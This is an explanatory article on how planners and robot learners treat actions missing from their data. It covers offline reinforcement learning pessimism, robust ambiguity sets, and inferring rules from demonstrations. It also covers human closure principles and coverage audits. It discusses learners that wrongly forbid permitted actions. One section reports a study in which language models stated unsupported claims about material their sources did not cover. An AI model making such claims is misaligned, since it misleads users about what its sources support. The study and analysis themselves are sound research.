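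This method comes with a guarantee that depends on how well the log covers the best policy. For each state and action, divide the share of time that the best policy spends there by its share of the data, and let C be the largest of these ratios. To get within ε of the best policy's value with high probability, the planner needs a number of transitions proportional to

S × C / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

where S is the number of states, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the best policy spends 10% of its time on a step that makes up only 1% of the data, C is at least 10, and the planner needs ten times as much data as it would if the two shares always matched. No method can do substantially better in the worst case.

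This guarantee doesn't require the log to cover bad actions. If the wet ramp is slippery, the best policy is to cross when it is dry and detour when it is wet, as the drivers did, so C is 1. But if the wet ramp is safe, the best policy includes wet crossings, and the log contains none. C is then infinite and the guarantee no longer applies, because positivity fails for an action the best policy takes. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that no method can reliably improve on existing behaviour in such a case without further assumptions.

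### Ending the plan where the model is unreliable

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, apply pessimism to the learned model itself. Their method has four steps:

1. Learn a model of the transitions from the log.
2. Mark each pair of state and action as known if the model is guaranteed to be accurate there, and as unknown otherwise.
3. Make every unknown pair lead to an extra state called HALT, which the planner can never leave and which gives a large penalty at every step.
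4. Plan in this altered model with any standard method.

The MOReL paper proves that a policy's value in the altered model is approximately a lower limit on its real value, so a plan that looks good in the model should also work in reality. In tests on 20 combinations of task and dataset, MOReL matched or beat the best known results on 12, compared with 5 for the best earlier algorithm.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this sharp division with methods that subtract a graded penalty. Under a sharp division, an action might count as unknown after three tries and fully known after 30, whereas a graded penalty falls a little with every try.

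A neural network's accuracy is hard to guarantee, so programmers use a substitute. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual one, which is to train several models on the same data and mark a pair as unknown if the models' predictions differ by more than a set amount. This fails if all the models make the same mistake. Models trained on successful dry crossings could all predict that a wet crossing will succeed, and the software would then mark it as known. Many robot world models similarly predict success for actions that fail. Counting has a similar weakness. If the log doesn't record whether the floor was wet, crossing from the foot of the ramp has a count of 300 whether the floor is wet or dry.

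### Ambiguity sets for unseen outcomes

On the dry ramp, a planner that assumed the worst would ignore 300 clean crossings, while one that took the observed frequencies as exact would treat a slip as impossible. Distributionally robust optimization is a compromise between these approaches. The planner uses an ambiguity set, the set of probability distributions it still considers possible given its data. It calculates each action's highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, then chooses the action for which this worst-case loss is lowest.

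*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) describes two extremes. A planner minimises expected loss if the set of distributions it considers contains only one, and plans for the worst outcome if the set contains every distribution. An untried action belongs at the second extreme, because the log has no data on it that could rule out any distribution. The worst case for a wet crossing is therefore the full 1,000 minutes, so the planner detours, as it does with lower confidence bounds.

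For a tried action, the set usually contains every distribution within a certain distance, called the radius, of the observed frequencies. Many researchers call such a set a ball. They often measure the distance with a φ-divergence,

D(p, q) = Σ q(i) × φ(p(i)/q(i))

where q(i) is the observed frequency of outcome i, p(i) is its probability under the distribution in question, and φ is a convex function that equals zero at 1. The choice of φ determines whether the set can include unseen outcomes. Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, say that a divergence can "pop" an outcome if its set can give a positive probability to something with an observed frequency of zero. A divergence can "suppress" an outcome if its set can give zero probability to something that did occur.

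To see which divergences can pop an outcome, write t for p(i)/q(i). The outcome's term in the sum is then

q(i) × φ(t) = p(i) × φ(t)/t

As q(i) shrinks to zero, t grows without limit. If φ(t)/t approaches a finite number, giving the unseen outcome a small probability adds only a small amount to the distance, so a distribution that does this can fit inside the ball. If φ(t)/t grows without limit, giving the unseen outcome any positive probability makes the distance infinite.

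The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory, has φ(t) = t ln t − t + 1. Dividing by t gives

φ(t)/t = ln t − 1 + 1/t

which grows without limit. A Kullback–Leibler ball around the observed frequencies therefore never includes a distribution that gives an unseen outcome a positive probability, whatever the radius.

| Divergence | φ(t)/t for very large t | Can pop an unseen outcome? | Can suppress an observed one? |
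|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | No limit | No | Yes |
| Reversed Kullback–Leibler | 1 | Yes | No |
| Total variation | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| J-divergence (the first two added together) | No limit | No | No |

The reversed version swaps p and q. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust planning, Kullback–Leibler is the most common φ-divergence in the field. So a planner can be called "robust" and still treat everything missing from its data as impossible. The name "Kullback–Leibler" doesn't by itself show whether a planner does this, because Love and Bayraksan note that some researchers use it for the reversed version. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann write in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) that much of the literature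 restricts its sets to outcomes that the reference distribution already allows. Under that restriction, even total variation can't give positive probability to an outcome that the reference distribution rules out.

### The ramp at 95% confidence

In the earlier example, all 300 crossings of the dry ramp were clean, so the observed frequencies are 1 for "top" and 0 for "slip". Suppose a slip causes a delay of 1,000 minutes and a safe crossing causes none. Let e be a possible slip rate.

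For the ordinary Kullback–Leibler ball, the distance is

(1 − e) × ln((1 − e)/1) + e × ln(e/0)

which is infinite for any e above zero. Only e = 0 is in the ball, so the worst-case expected cost is 0 minutes. It would also be 0 after only three crossings. An engineer who wanted a more cautious robot could increase the radius a thousandfold without changing the plan.

For the reversed divergence, the distance is

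1 × ln(1/(1 − e)) = −ln(1 − e)

With a radius of ln(20)/300, the ball contains every slip rate for which −ln(1 − e) is at most ln(20)/300. Multiplying by −300 and removing the logarithm turns this into

(1 − e)^300 ≥ 1/20

The left side is the probability of a clean log, so the ball contains exactly the slip rates at which the log would have at least a 5% chance of being clean. The highest is 0.99%, almost the same as the rule-of-three limit, and the worst case is about 10 minutes. Kuhn and his co-authors call this kind of ball a likelihood ambiguity set, because it keeps the distributions that make the data likely enough.

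For total variation, the distance is simply e. A standard way to choose the radius is Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie use to limit the gap between an observed frequency and the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no more than

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

For n = 300 and δ = 5%, this is 7.8%, so the worst-case cost is about 78 minutes.

| Ambiguity set | Highest slip rate | Worst-case cost | If the detour takes 5 minutes | If the detour takes 20 minutes |
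|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler, any radius | 0% | 0 minutes | Cross | Cross |
| Reversed Kullback–Leibler | 0.99% | 10 minutes | Detour | Cross |
| Total variation | 7.8% | 78 minutes | Detour | Detour |

The worst cases of 10 and 78 minutes differ only because the radii differ. With two outcomes, both sets are ranges of slip rates that start at zero, and a total-variation ball with a radius of 0.99% would give the same answer as the reversed divergence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a larger radius because it has to hold for every possible slip rate, including those near 50%, where the results of 300 crossings would vary most. That radius also shrinks only with the square root of the number of crossings, so it would take about 18,400 clean crossings to bring the worst case down to 10 minutes.

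A radius can also be too small. Love and Bayraksan and *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) both give a general formula for the radius based on the chi-square distribution. For the reversed divergence on the ramp, it gives a radius of 0.0064 and a worst case of 6.4 minutes. That radius excludes some slip rates that would still have up to a 15% chance of producing a clean log. The formula is an approximation for large samples and works poorly when one of the counts is zero.

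The planner with the Kullback–Leibler ball is sometimes right to cross. If the true slip rate is one in 500, a crossing loses two minutes on average, which is better than either detour. But if the true rate is 0.8%, which would still produce a log with no slips 9% of the time, a crossing loses eight minutes on average and the five-minute detour is better. The planner would cross even if a slip lost a million minutes, because it gives slips a probability of zero.

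### Which outcomes to list

An ambiguity set can only pop an outcome that someone has listed. Love and Bayraksan also prove that only the outcome with the highest cost can pop, so adding one outcome to the list can greatly change the worst case. Suppose an engineer adds "the ramp collapses", at a cost of 100,000 minutes. Under the reversed divergence, the worst-case distribution then gives the whole 0.99% to a collapse and nothing to a slip, and the worst-case cost of a crossing rises from 10 to about 990 minutes. If this ramp can't collapse, the planner is making the opposite error by treating the impossible as possible.

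The effect is greatest in small samples. In a test problem about building power stations, Love and Bayraksan used six scenarios for electricity demand and generator breakdowns. They assumed one observation of each scenario except the most expensive, which had none. The reversed divergence gave that scenario a worst-case probability of 63% at an approximate confidence level of 95%.

When experts have named plausible events that are missing from the data, they recommend a divergence that can give those events probability. When the scenarios come only from observation and nobody has much theoretical understanding of the problem, they suggest one that can't. *Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring* (2026) follows similar reasoning and chooses the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it excludes unobserved values. This avoids giving probability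 to arbitrary inventions, but it also makes a planner treat unseen outcomes as impossible when people know least about what can happen. In the ramp example, people need no special expertise to name a slip as a plausible event.

Worst cases can also add up to an unrealistic total, just as separate rule-of-three limits do. If each ramp on a route has its own ambiguity set, the planner assumes that every ramp has the highest slip rate its set allows, all at once. A single set for the whole trip avoids this.

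### The price of pessimism

A pessimistic planner will pass over a good action if nobody has tried it. Kidambi and colleagues calculate a limit on the resulting loss. Apart from errors that shrink with more data or better planning, the gap between MOReL's policy and the best policy is at most

(2R/(1 − γ)) × E[γ^T]

where R is the largest possible reward for one step, and T is the step at which the best policy first uses an unknown pair of state and action. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ^T is 0.90 if this happens after 10 steps, but only 0.007 if it happens after 500. Pessimism can therefore be expensive when the best plan starts with something new, and costs little when the new part comes late. The method may also mark a pair as unknown when the model is in fact accurate there, because it requires a guarantee of accuracy.

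Pessimism adds five minutes to each wet trip if the wet ramp is safe to cross, and saves 995 minutes per trip if wheels slip on every wet crossing. Crossing has the shorter expected trip time only if the probability that the wet ramp is slippery is below 0.5%, and the planner can't estimate that probability from the log.

Pessimism also preserves the gap in the data if the robot's trips are added to the log. The robot detours whenever the floor is wet, so its trips include no wet crossings, and a planner trained on them will detour again.

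The same thing can happen on the dry ramp, even though people have tried it. With the reversed divergence and a five-minute detour, the planner avoids the ramp because its worst-case estimate of the delay there is 10 minutes. After about 600 clean crossings, that estimate would fall below five minutes and the planner would start to cross. But its data contain only 300, and it won't add the other 300 while it avoids the ramp. The drivers crossed without calculating a worst case, so they would eventually have reached 600.

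An optimistic planner would get the missing evidence by crossing, at the risk of a slip, while a pessimistic planner with a fixed log can't get it. Steier advises engineers whose data cover the relevant actions poorly to report a range for how well a policy might do, and to wait for more data before deploying it.

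## Does never seeing an action mean that it is forbidden?

A robot that learns rules by watching people may find no record of drivers crossing the loading bay in the warehouse log and conclude that crossing is forbidden, when the drivers just had no deliveries on the far side.

The log contains evidence of what people usually do (a descriptive norm), but the robot needs evidence of what they may or must do (a prescriptive norm). The two often differ. Hardly anyone walks to work backwards, although nobody forbids it, and plenty of people cross the road illegally.

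### When avoidance suggests a rule

The absence of an action is evidence of a rule against it only if people would otherwise have taken that action. Suppose ten drivers each make one trip on which the loading bay is a shortcut, and without a rule each has a 50% chance of taking it. The chance that all ten go around is then 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. If a rule forbids the shortcut and everyone obeys it, all ten are certain to go around, so this outcome is 1,024 times as likely with the rule as without it.

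Now suppose that the shortcut saves only a few seconds and involves opening a heavy gate, so each driver has just a 1% chance of taking it. Without a rule, the chance that all ten go around is 0.99^10, or about 90%. The same ten trips now favour "forbidden" by only 1.1 to 1.

These ratios multiply the robot's starting odds. If those were 100 to 1 against a rule, they would become about 10 to 1 in favour in the first case and about 90 to 1 against in the second. The calculation also assumes that the drivers chose independently. If one instructor taught all ten the same route, their trips are closer to one choice than to ten, and the ratio in the first case could be as low as 2 to 1.

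*From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how people learn a language. A phrase's absence is informative only to a learner who knows the situations in which people could have used it.

Even a ratio of 1,024 to 1 shows only that the drivers had some reason to go around, which could be a rule, a weak floor or a false rumour about a weak floor. The detours around the wet ramp are the same kind of evidence. If the drivers wanted to save time, they must have had a reason not to cross, but the log doesn't contain it.

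### Finding the most likely constraints

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The paper uses "constraint" for anything that people must not or cannot do. In its example, the law forbids driving a car faster than 100 km/h, and the car's engine is too weak to accelerate at more than 4 m/s². The algorithm treats both constraints the same way, so it can't tell whether an action is forbidden or impossible.

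The algorithm needs a model of the possible routes, some demonstrations, and a reward that describes what the demonstrators want, such as a short trip. It assumes that demonstrators usually choose well but sometimes don't, so that the probability of a route with total reward R is proportional to e^R. Adding a constraint C removes every route that breaks it and makes the remaining routes proportionally more likely. Let P(C) be the probability that someone without the constraint would take a route that breaks it. If N demonstrations all respect C, adding it multiplies their probability by

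1/(1 − P(C))^N

With P(C) = 1/2 and N = 10, this is again 1,024. Among the constraints that no demonstration breaks, the most likely single constraint is therefore the one that people would have broken most often.

However, this factor is never less than 1, so adding a constraint that nobody broke can't make the demonstrations less probable. A learner that may choose any set of constraints will forbid everything missing from the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time:

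1. Start with no constraints and calculate how many routes would include each place, action or other feature.
2. Rule out any constraint that a demonstration breaks. From the rest, add the one that would exclude the most probable routes.
3. Recalculate the probabilities of the remaining routes.
4. Repeat until the next constraint would improve the match between predicted and observed routes by less than a chosen threshold.

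Computer scientists call such an algorithm greedy, because it takes the best next step without looking further ahead. After two steps, its constraints are still guaranteed to exclude at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair would, and the figure never falls below about 63%, however many steps it takes. This guarantee is about how well the constraints explain the data, not whether they exist, and they may not.

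Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, with 100 demonstrations of trips from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. It correctly found constraints on places, actions and other features, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Hardly anyone would make that move on the way to the bottom right corner even if it were allowed, so the demonstrations provided little evidence of the ban.

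The algorithm inferred more false constraints when it had fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions could match the demonstrations closely even though many of its constraints were false. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, it identified the obstacle but also marked three patches of open floor as off limits.

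### What the demonstrators wanted

All of this depends on knowing what the demonstrators were trying to do. The 50% chance of taking the shortcut across the loading bay is based on the assumption that drivers want to save time. If they care more about a smooth ride and the bay has a bumpy floor, the chance might be 1%, and their detours would be almost no evidence of a rule. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of goals and constraints can produce the same behaviour. Researchers therefore usually assume they know the goals and try to infer only the constraints.

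Scobee and Sastry had a better basis for their test with volunteers, because they had first recorded people crossing the same floor without the obstacle and learned which routes people preferred. A warehouse operator could do something similar with a log from before a suspected rule took effect.

The algorithm also assumes that every demonstrator respects every constraint. If one driver in 300 crosses the loading bay, the algorithm can no longer infer that the bay is forbidden, so it can miss a real rule that people occasionally break. It can also mistake something that people merely dislike for something forbidden.

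*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to neural networks, which can handle continuous movements as well as squares on a grid. During training, a penalty encourages the network to forbid as little as possible. A cartoon in the paper shows two bridges, with a lion on the shorter one. An expert who knows about the lion takes the longer bridge. A robot that watches the expert can learn to avoid the shorter bridge without knowing that lions exist. This keeps the robot safe, but the robot will keep avoiding the bridge after the lion has left.

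### Learning from permitted examples alone

If the demonstrators obeyed the rules, every action they took is permitted. The actions they never took include both permitted and forbidden ones, and the log doesn't show which are which. Learning to classify actions from such data is a case of positive-unlabeled learning, in which a classifier learns from known positives (here, the observed actions) and an unlabeled mix of positives and negatives.

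The simplest approach is to train a classifier to tell the demonstrated actions from all the others. For an action with features x, it estimates P(demonstrated | x). Using this score as the probability that the action is permitted would be a mistake, because many permitted actions go undemonstrated. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published a correction in 2008. Since only permitted actions get demonstrated,

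P(demonstrated | x) = P(permitted | x) × P(demonstrated | permitted, x)

Now assume that the last term is the same for every permitted action. It then equals c, the share of permitted actions that get demonstrated, and dividing by it gives

P(permitted | x) = P(demonstrated | x)/c

With c = 0.2, an action with a score of 0.15 is 75% likely to be permitted. Suppose 100 actions have the same features and the demonstrators used 15 of them. Because c = 0.2, those 15 are a fifth of the permitted actions, so 75 are permitted, including 60 that nobody demonstrated, and 25 are forbidden. A classifier without the correction would label all 100 forbidden because 0.15 is below its cutoff of 0.5, which the correction lowers to 0.1.

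### The fire exit

Suppose the warehouse has a fire exit that anyone may use, but people rarely do. Using it gets a score of 0.02. Dividing by 0.2 gives a 10% chance that this is permitted, so the robot will assign a 90% chance that it is forbidden.

The correction fails here because it assumes that labels are selected completely at random, meaning that every permitted action has the same chance of being demonstrated, whatever its features. But drivers choose actions that help them with their work, and using the fire exit seldom does. Its own chance of being demonstrated is 0.02, and dividing by that would give the right answer of 100%. Ecologists make the same mistake if they use a loud frog's detection probability for a quiet one.

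The assumption also fails for popular actions. A busy aisle with a score of 0.6 would come out as 300% likely to be permitted. That error is easier to notice than the fire exit's 10%, which looks like a reasonable probability.

### Why the data can't supply c

Even if every permitted action did have the same chance of being demonstrated, someone would still have to find out what that chance is. The log contains evidence only about the product

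share demonstrated = c × share permitted

Suppose drivers demonstrated 10% of all possible actions. Then c, the share of permitted actions that drivers demonstrate, could be 0.2, with half of all actions permitted, or 0.1, with every action permitted. A longer log wouldn't help us choose between these explanations.

One way around this is to assume that some actions are certain to be permitted, given their features. The score of such an action is c, so the highest score in the data is an estimate of c. If the highest score is 0.2, the estimate of c is 0.2, and the action with a score of 0.15 is 75% likely to be permitted. But the same scores could also arise if even the most promising actions had only a 50% chance of being permitted. In that case c would be 0.4, and the action with a score of 0.15 would be 37.5% likely to be permitted.

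Alternatively, a person can choose c. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, describe both options and set c by hand in their experiments. They see it as expressing the user's belief about how much is forbidden.

### Measuring errors without forbidden examples

Another approach changes how the classifier trains. A classifier makes two kinds of error, rejecting permitted actions and accepting forbidden ones. Measuring the second kind seems to require examples of forbidden actions. Marthinus du Plessis, Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama showed in the mid-2010s that subtraction can replace them. The forbidden actions that a classifier accepts are all the actions it accepts minus the permitted ones it accepts. If π is the share of all possible actions that are permitted, then

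error rate = π × (share of demonstrated actions rejected) + (share of all actions accepted) − π × (share of demonstrated actions accepted)

This is the unbiased risk estimator, which is right on average if π is correct and the demonstrated actions are a random sample of the permitted ones. Suppose half of all actions are permitted, and a classifier accepts 90% of the demonstrated actions and 46% of all actions. Its estimated error rate is 5% + 46% − 45% = 6%. For training, researchers replace these shares with smoother measures of error.

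A flexible neural network can exploit this formula by memorising its training data. If it accepts every demonstrated action and rejects every unlabeled one, its estimated error rate is 0% + 0% − 50% = −50%. A real error rate can't be negative, but training still pushes the network towards this result, and the network then treats everything it has never seen as forbidden.

In 2017 Ryuichi Kiryo and the same three researchers proposed the non-negative risk estimator. The last two terms of the formula represent forbidden actions that the classifier accepts, so their true total can't be negative. The new estimator replaces any negative estimate of that total with zero, and the training procedure adjusts the network to raise the estimate when it falls too low. This reduces memorisation. But someone still has to supply π, which is as hard as supplying c. The fire exit also still looks forbidden,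 because the demonstrated actions are not a random sample of the permitted ones.

### Constraint learners for robots

Peng and Billard applied positive-unlabeled learning to robots in two papers from 2024. In both, a program looks for routes that earn more reward than the demonstrations. Such a route probably breaks a constraint somewhere, since otherwise the demonstrator could have taken it. But much of the route may be fine, so the learner treats every point on it as unlabeled. Places that no reward-seeking program would visit don't count as evidence, which is part of the earlier argument about shortcuts.

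The first paper uses the Elkan–Noto correction. Peng and Billard tested it on three simulated tasks, with 6 to 45 demonstrations each. On the two tasks with more complex constraints, it located the forbidden areas more accurately than the method of Anwar's team and led to fewer violations. On the third, where the robot only had to stay on one side of a straight wall, the two methods did about equally well. Some errors remained in places the demonstrations didn't cover well, which Peng and Billard consider a basic limit on learning constraints without other knowledge.

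In their second paper, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) drop the assumption of random selection. They call it potentially unrealistic because it requires the demonstrators and the reward-seeking program to divide their time similarly among the permitted places. Their new method, PUCL, first marks a point as reliably forbidden if the program visits it and it lies farther than a set distance from the nearest demonstrated points. PUCL then trains an ordinary classifier to tell these points from the demonstrated ones.

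The distance again reflects a belief about how much is forbidden. If it is zero, nearly everything the program visits outside the demonstrations counts as forbidden. For a simulated robot whose position and motion take 18 numbers to describe, the researchers chose the distance by assuming that about 80% of the points an unconstrained program visited were forbidden.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to learn hidden speed limits from 30 demonstrations. With PUCL, it exceeded the true limits in 3.47% of steps, compared with 28.1% with the method of Anwar's team. In another test, the arm had to avoid tall cylinders. Two versions of PUCL each kept violations below 1% and marked at least 94% of the truly forbidden space as forbidden. But only 42% of the space that one version marked, and 48% for the other, was really forbidden.

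More than half of what PUCL ruled out in that test was therefore actually allowed. The low violation rate doesn't show this, because a robot doesn't violate any constraints by avoiding allowed actions. The extra restrictions matter little for an arm with plenty of free space around it, but they might leave a forklift in narrow aisles with no route.

### Learning constraints without unsafe data

A reward-seeking program that tries out better routes on a real robot may crash it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replace these trials with simulated ones. Their method, CF-KKT, learns from safe demonstrations how the robot moves. It then takes short stretches of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly at random, and predicts the result. If the altered version would earn more reward, including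 the reward expected afterwards, the method treats it as an example of forbidden behavior.

The researchers prove that this inference is valid under ideal conditions, where the demonstrator always takes the best permitted route and the predictions are perfect. Suppose an altered stretch of the route earned more and broke no constraint. The demonstrator could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way, and earned a higher total. That contradicts the assumption that the demonstrator took the best permitted route, so an altered stretch that earns more must break a constraint somewhere.

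The method also uses the demonstrations themselves. The "KKT" in its name refers to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the best solution to a constrained problem normally has to meet. Roughly, if a demonstrator passes up an easy gain, a constraint must be preventing them from taking it at that point.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues scored each method by dividing the area it correctly marked as forbidden by the total area that was either marked or truly forbidden. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the best earlier method, which also had access to recordings that could contain violations. When a planner used the learned maps, the share of steps that broke a constraint fell from 14–21% to 4–9%.

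The maze experiments tested where each method placed the forbidden areas, but not how well it judged their total size, because the researchers marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for every method. Someone using one of these methods on a new problem would have to decide how much to forbid.

On five harder tasks with simulated walking or running robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with the same earlier method. The largest reduction was from 87.5 violations per 1,000 steps to 2.8. CF-KKT earned more reward than the earlier method on two of the tasks and less on the other three.

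The proof depends on demonstrators who know every permitted option. If the warehouse drivers never noticed that the gate to the loading bay was unlocked, the method would treat their detours as evidence of a constraint. Similarly, if the model wrongly predicts that a permitted route saves time, the drivers will seem to be avoiding it because of a rule. Zhang and colleagues say they don't expect their assumptions to hold exactly in practice, and they list the accuracy of predictions away from the demonstrations as a limitation.

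### How people fill gaps in rules

People face a similar problem when they learn a few rules and then encounter a case the rules don't cover. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, compare two closure principles, which are assumptions that settle every remaining case. The principle of liberty permits anything not expressly forbidden, while the principle of residual prohibition forbids anything not expressly permitted. Programs that reason with logic often make a comparable choice about facts. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes the closed-world assumption, by which a program concludes that any statement it can't prove is false, on the grounds that it would have found a proof if there were one.

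Nichols and Gaus expected people's choices to depend on the kind of rules they had heard, because a helpful teacher picks informative examples. A teacher who lists forbidden places would presumably list all of them, so the other places are probably allowed. If the teacher lists permitted places instead, the others are probably forbidden. The experiments confirmed both predictions. People who learned one rule of each kind still tended to assume that anything the rules didn't mention was allowed, although this tendency was weaker when the action could do harm.

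*Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) at first found weaker evidence for residual prohibition. In two of its experiments, with 114 and 49 participants, only people who had learned prohibitions gave answers that differed reliably from chance. A later experiment with 93 participants found a large difference between people taught permissions and people taught prohibitions. One participant reasoned that if a certain barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that".

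In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated this test with 80 adults. With another 40 adults, they extended it to rules about what one must do. The participants read about a farm with four barns, where older mice teach the rules. The rule book contained only two rules, both about the red and yellow barns, and the researchers asked about the green one. They also gave 103 children aged four to six a simpler version with words such as "okay" and "have to".

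| The two rules | Adults' average rating of visiting the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible) | Children who said it was okay |
|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit the red and yellow barns | 1.93 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 25 of 35 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 10 of 33 |

Adults and children gave similar answers after hearing permissions or prohibitions, although the children's result for permissions narrowly missed statistical significance. Among children who heard prohibitions, the older ones were more likely to say that the green barn was okay. But when the rules were obligations, adults tended to think that a mouse that has done its duty may go where it likes, while most children said that the green barn was not okay. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may enforce rules strictly or confuse what one should do with what one can do,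 a confusion that may also affect their judgments of what is possible. The results for children are preliminary because fewer than the planned 120 were tested.

The adults' answers make sense because they knew that the list was complete and that a teacher had chosen it. The warehouse log resembles a list of permitted actions, so a robot that reasoned like the adults would conclude that everything else is forbidden. But the drivers chose their routes to deliver pallets, not to teach anyone the rules. If the fire exit were missing from a manager's complete list of permitted doors, that would be strong evidence that it is forbidden. Its absence from the log is much weaker evidence, because drivers would rarely use it even if it were permitted.

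Even an explicit instruction may not be a rule. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* points out that "Don't approach rattlesnakes" is advice, while "Don't hit your brother" is a rule. When people hear "Don't dax!", with an invented verb, they can't know whether it is advice or a rule. If they tend to assume it is a rule and pass it on, a rule that nobody intended can emerge. Robots that learn from each other's logs could turn a habit into a rule in the same way.

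### Choosing a default

Software that reasons about rules also needs a closure principle, a default for actions that no rule covers. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) recommends choosing the default according to the action. It is more reasonable to treat sensitive actions, such as sharing a user's information, as forbidden unless permitted, and simple ones, such as walking or sitting, as permitted unless forbidden. This agrees with the finding that people are less willing to assume an action is permitted when it could do harm.

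A robot with the same evidence about two actions could reasonably treat them differently, because the consequences of wrongly taking or wrongly avoiding each one may differ. Suppose crossing the loading bay saves two minutes, but breaking a rule there is as bad, on average, as losing 200 minutes, because it endangers people unloading lorries. Crossing is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is forbidden is below 1%. If the only consequence of breaking the rule is a four-minute delay while a supervisor complains, crossing is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 50%.

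Gaus and Nichols argue for liberty as the general principle of social morality, because an open society constantly faces new circumstances and has to explore them. Under residual prohibition, nobody could try anything new until someone had permitted it. Because their argument is about people living together, it applies less well to a machine that can repeat a harmful mistake in a thousand warehouses before anyone notices.

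### How language models fill gaps

Language models increasingly act on written instructions that don't cover every case, but there is little direct evidence about which closure principle they follow. The closest evidence concerns missing facts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested two fairly small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, with reference material that covered only some parts of each question. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama on about 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate ranged from 40% for questions about family rights to 97% for questions about job automation.

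One added sentence telling the models to stay within the material reduced these figures to 0% and 6%. The models could evidently withhold an answer when the material didn't cover something, but they usually didn't unless told to. A small drawback of the instruction was that Llama then also withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

If this habit extends to rules, a model may state that an unlisted action is permitted or forbidden when it should say that the rules don't cover it. The experiment doesn't show which of the two it would choose. Researchers could find out with a version of the barn test that allows the answer "the rules don't say". They could also replace the rule book with a record of which barns the mice visited. If a model calls the green barn forbidden as often after reading the record as after reading a complete list of permissions, it is treating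 what the mice usually do as a rule about what they may do.

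## How can the error be found and corrected?

The gap in the wet-ramp data is visible in the warehouse log before anyone trains a model on it, so the easiest check is a coverage audit. The auditor lists the situations that matter and the actions the robot could take, then counts how often the log records each action in each situation.

| Situation | Cross the ramp | Detour | Cross the loading bay |
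|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, light load | 296 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, heavy load | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wet, light load | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Wet, heavy load | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Eight of the twelve cells are empty, and two have so few observations that they are easy to overlook in the totals. The 300 clean crossings put an upper limit of 1% on the dry ramp's overall slip rate, but the four with heavy loads are consistent with a slip rate of up to 53% for such loads.

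The auditor then writes a likely reason beside each empty cell. The counts don't contain the reasons, so the auditor has to ask people. Drivers might explain that the wet ramp looks slippery, and that nobody detours on dry days because it wastes five minutes. A supervisor would know whether a rule covers the loading bay. The auditor should write "impossible" only when there is a physical reason. Zivich and colleagues give the example of penicillin for patients with a known allergy. Doctors avoid prescribing it but sometimes do so by mistake, so the probability is above zero. Records of such mistakes are worth looking for, because they may be the only evidence of what the avoided action does.

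Sometimes nobody knows whether a cell is empty by chance or because of how people chose their actions. Zivich and his co-authors point out that remedies for cells left empty by people's choices also work for cells left empty by chance, but not the other way round. For example, restricting the robot to situations that the log covers is safe in both cases.

More detail makes an audit harder. With ten grades of dampness and 35 types of load, the table would need 1,050 cells for the same three actions, but the log has only 333 trips. The auditor can merge cells, but this assumes that the merged situations behave alike. For example, merging "wet" with "dry" would hide the danger by filling the gap in the table.

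### Counting the types of outcome nobody has seen

The auditor can only look for outcomes that someone has thought of. Capture–recapture methods estimate how many outcomes no one has thought of. Biologists developed these methods to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, and if most of the next catch is already marked, few animals remain uncaught. Anne Chao's formula (Chao1), used earlier for unseen types of load, applies the same idea to f₁, the number of types seen once, and f₂, the number seen twice.

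Suppose the warehouse's incident book describes 40 incidents of 11 types, of which five types appear once and two appear twice. Chao1 gives

unseen types ≥ f₁²/(2f₂) = 25/4 ≈ 6

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use the method in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search missed. They prefer a bias-corrected version, f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which also works when no type appears exactly twice. This version gives 20/6, or about three, for the incident book. The book therefore probably lacks at least three to six types of incident.

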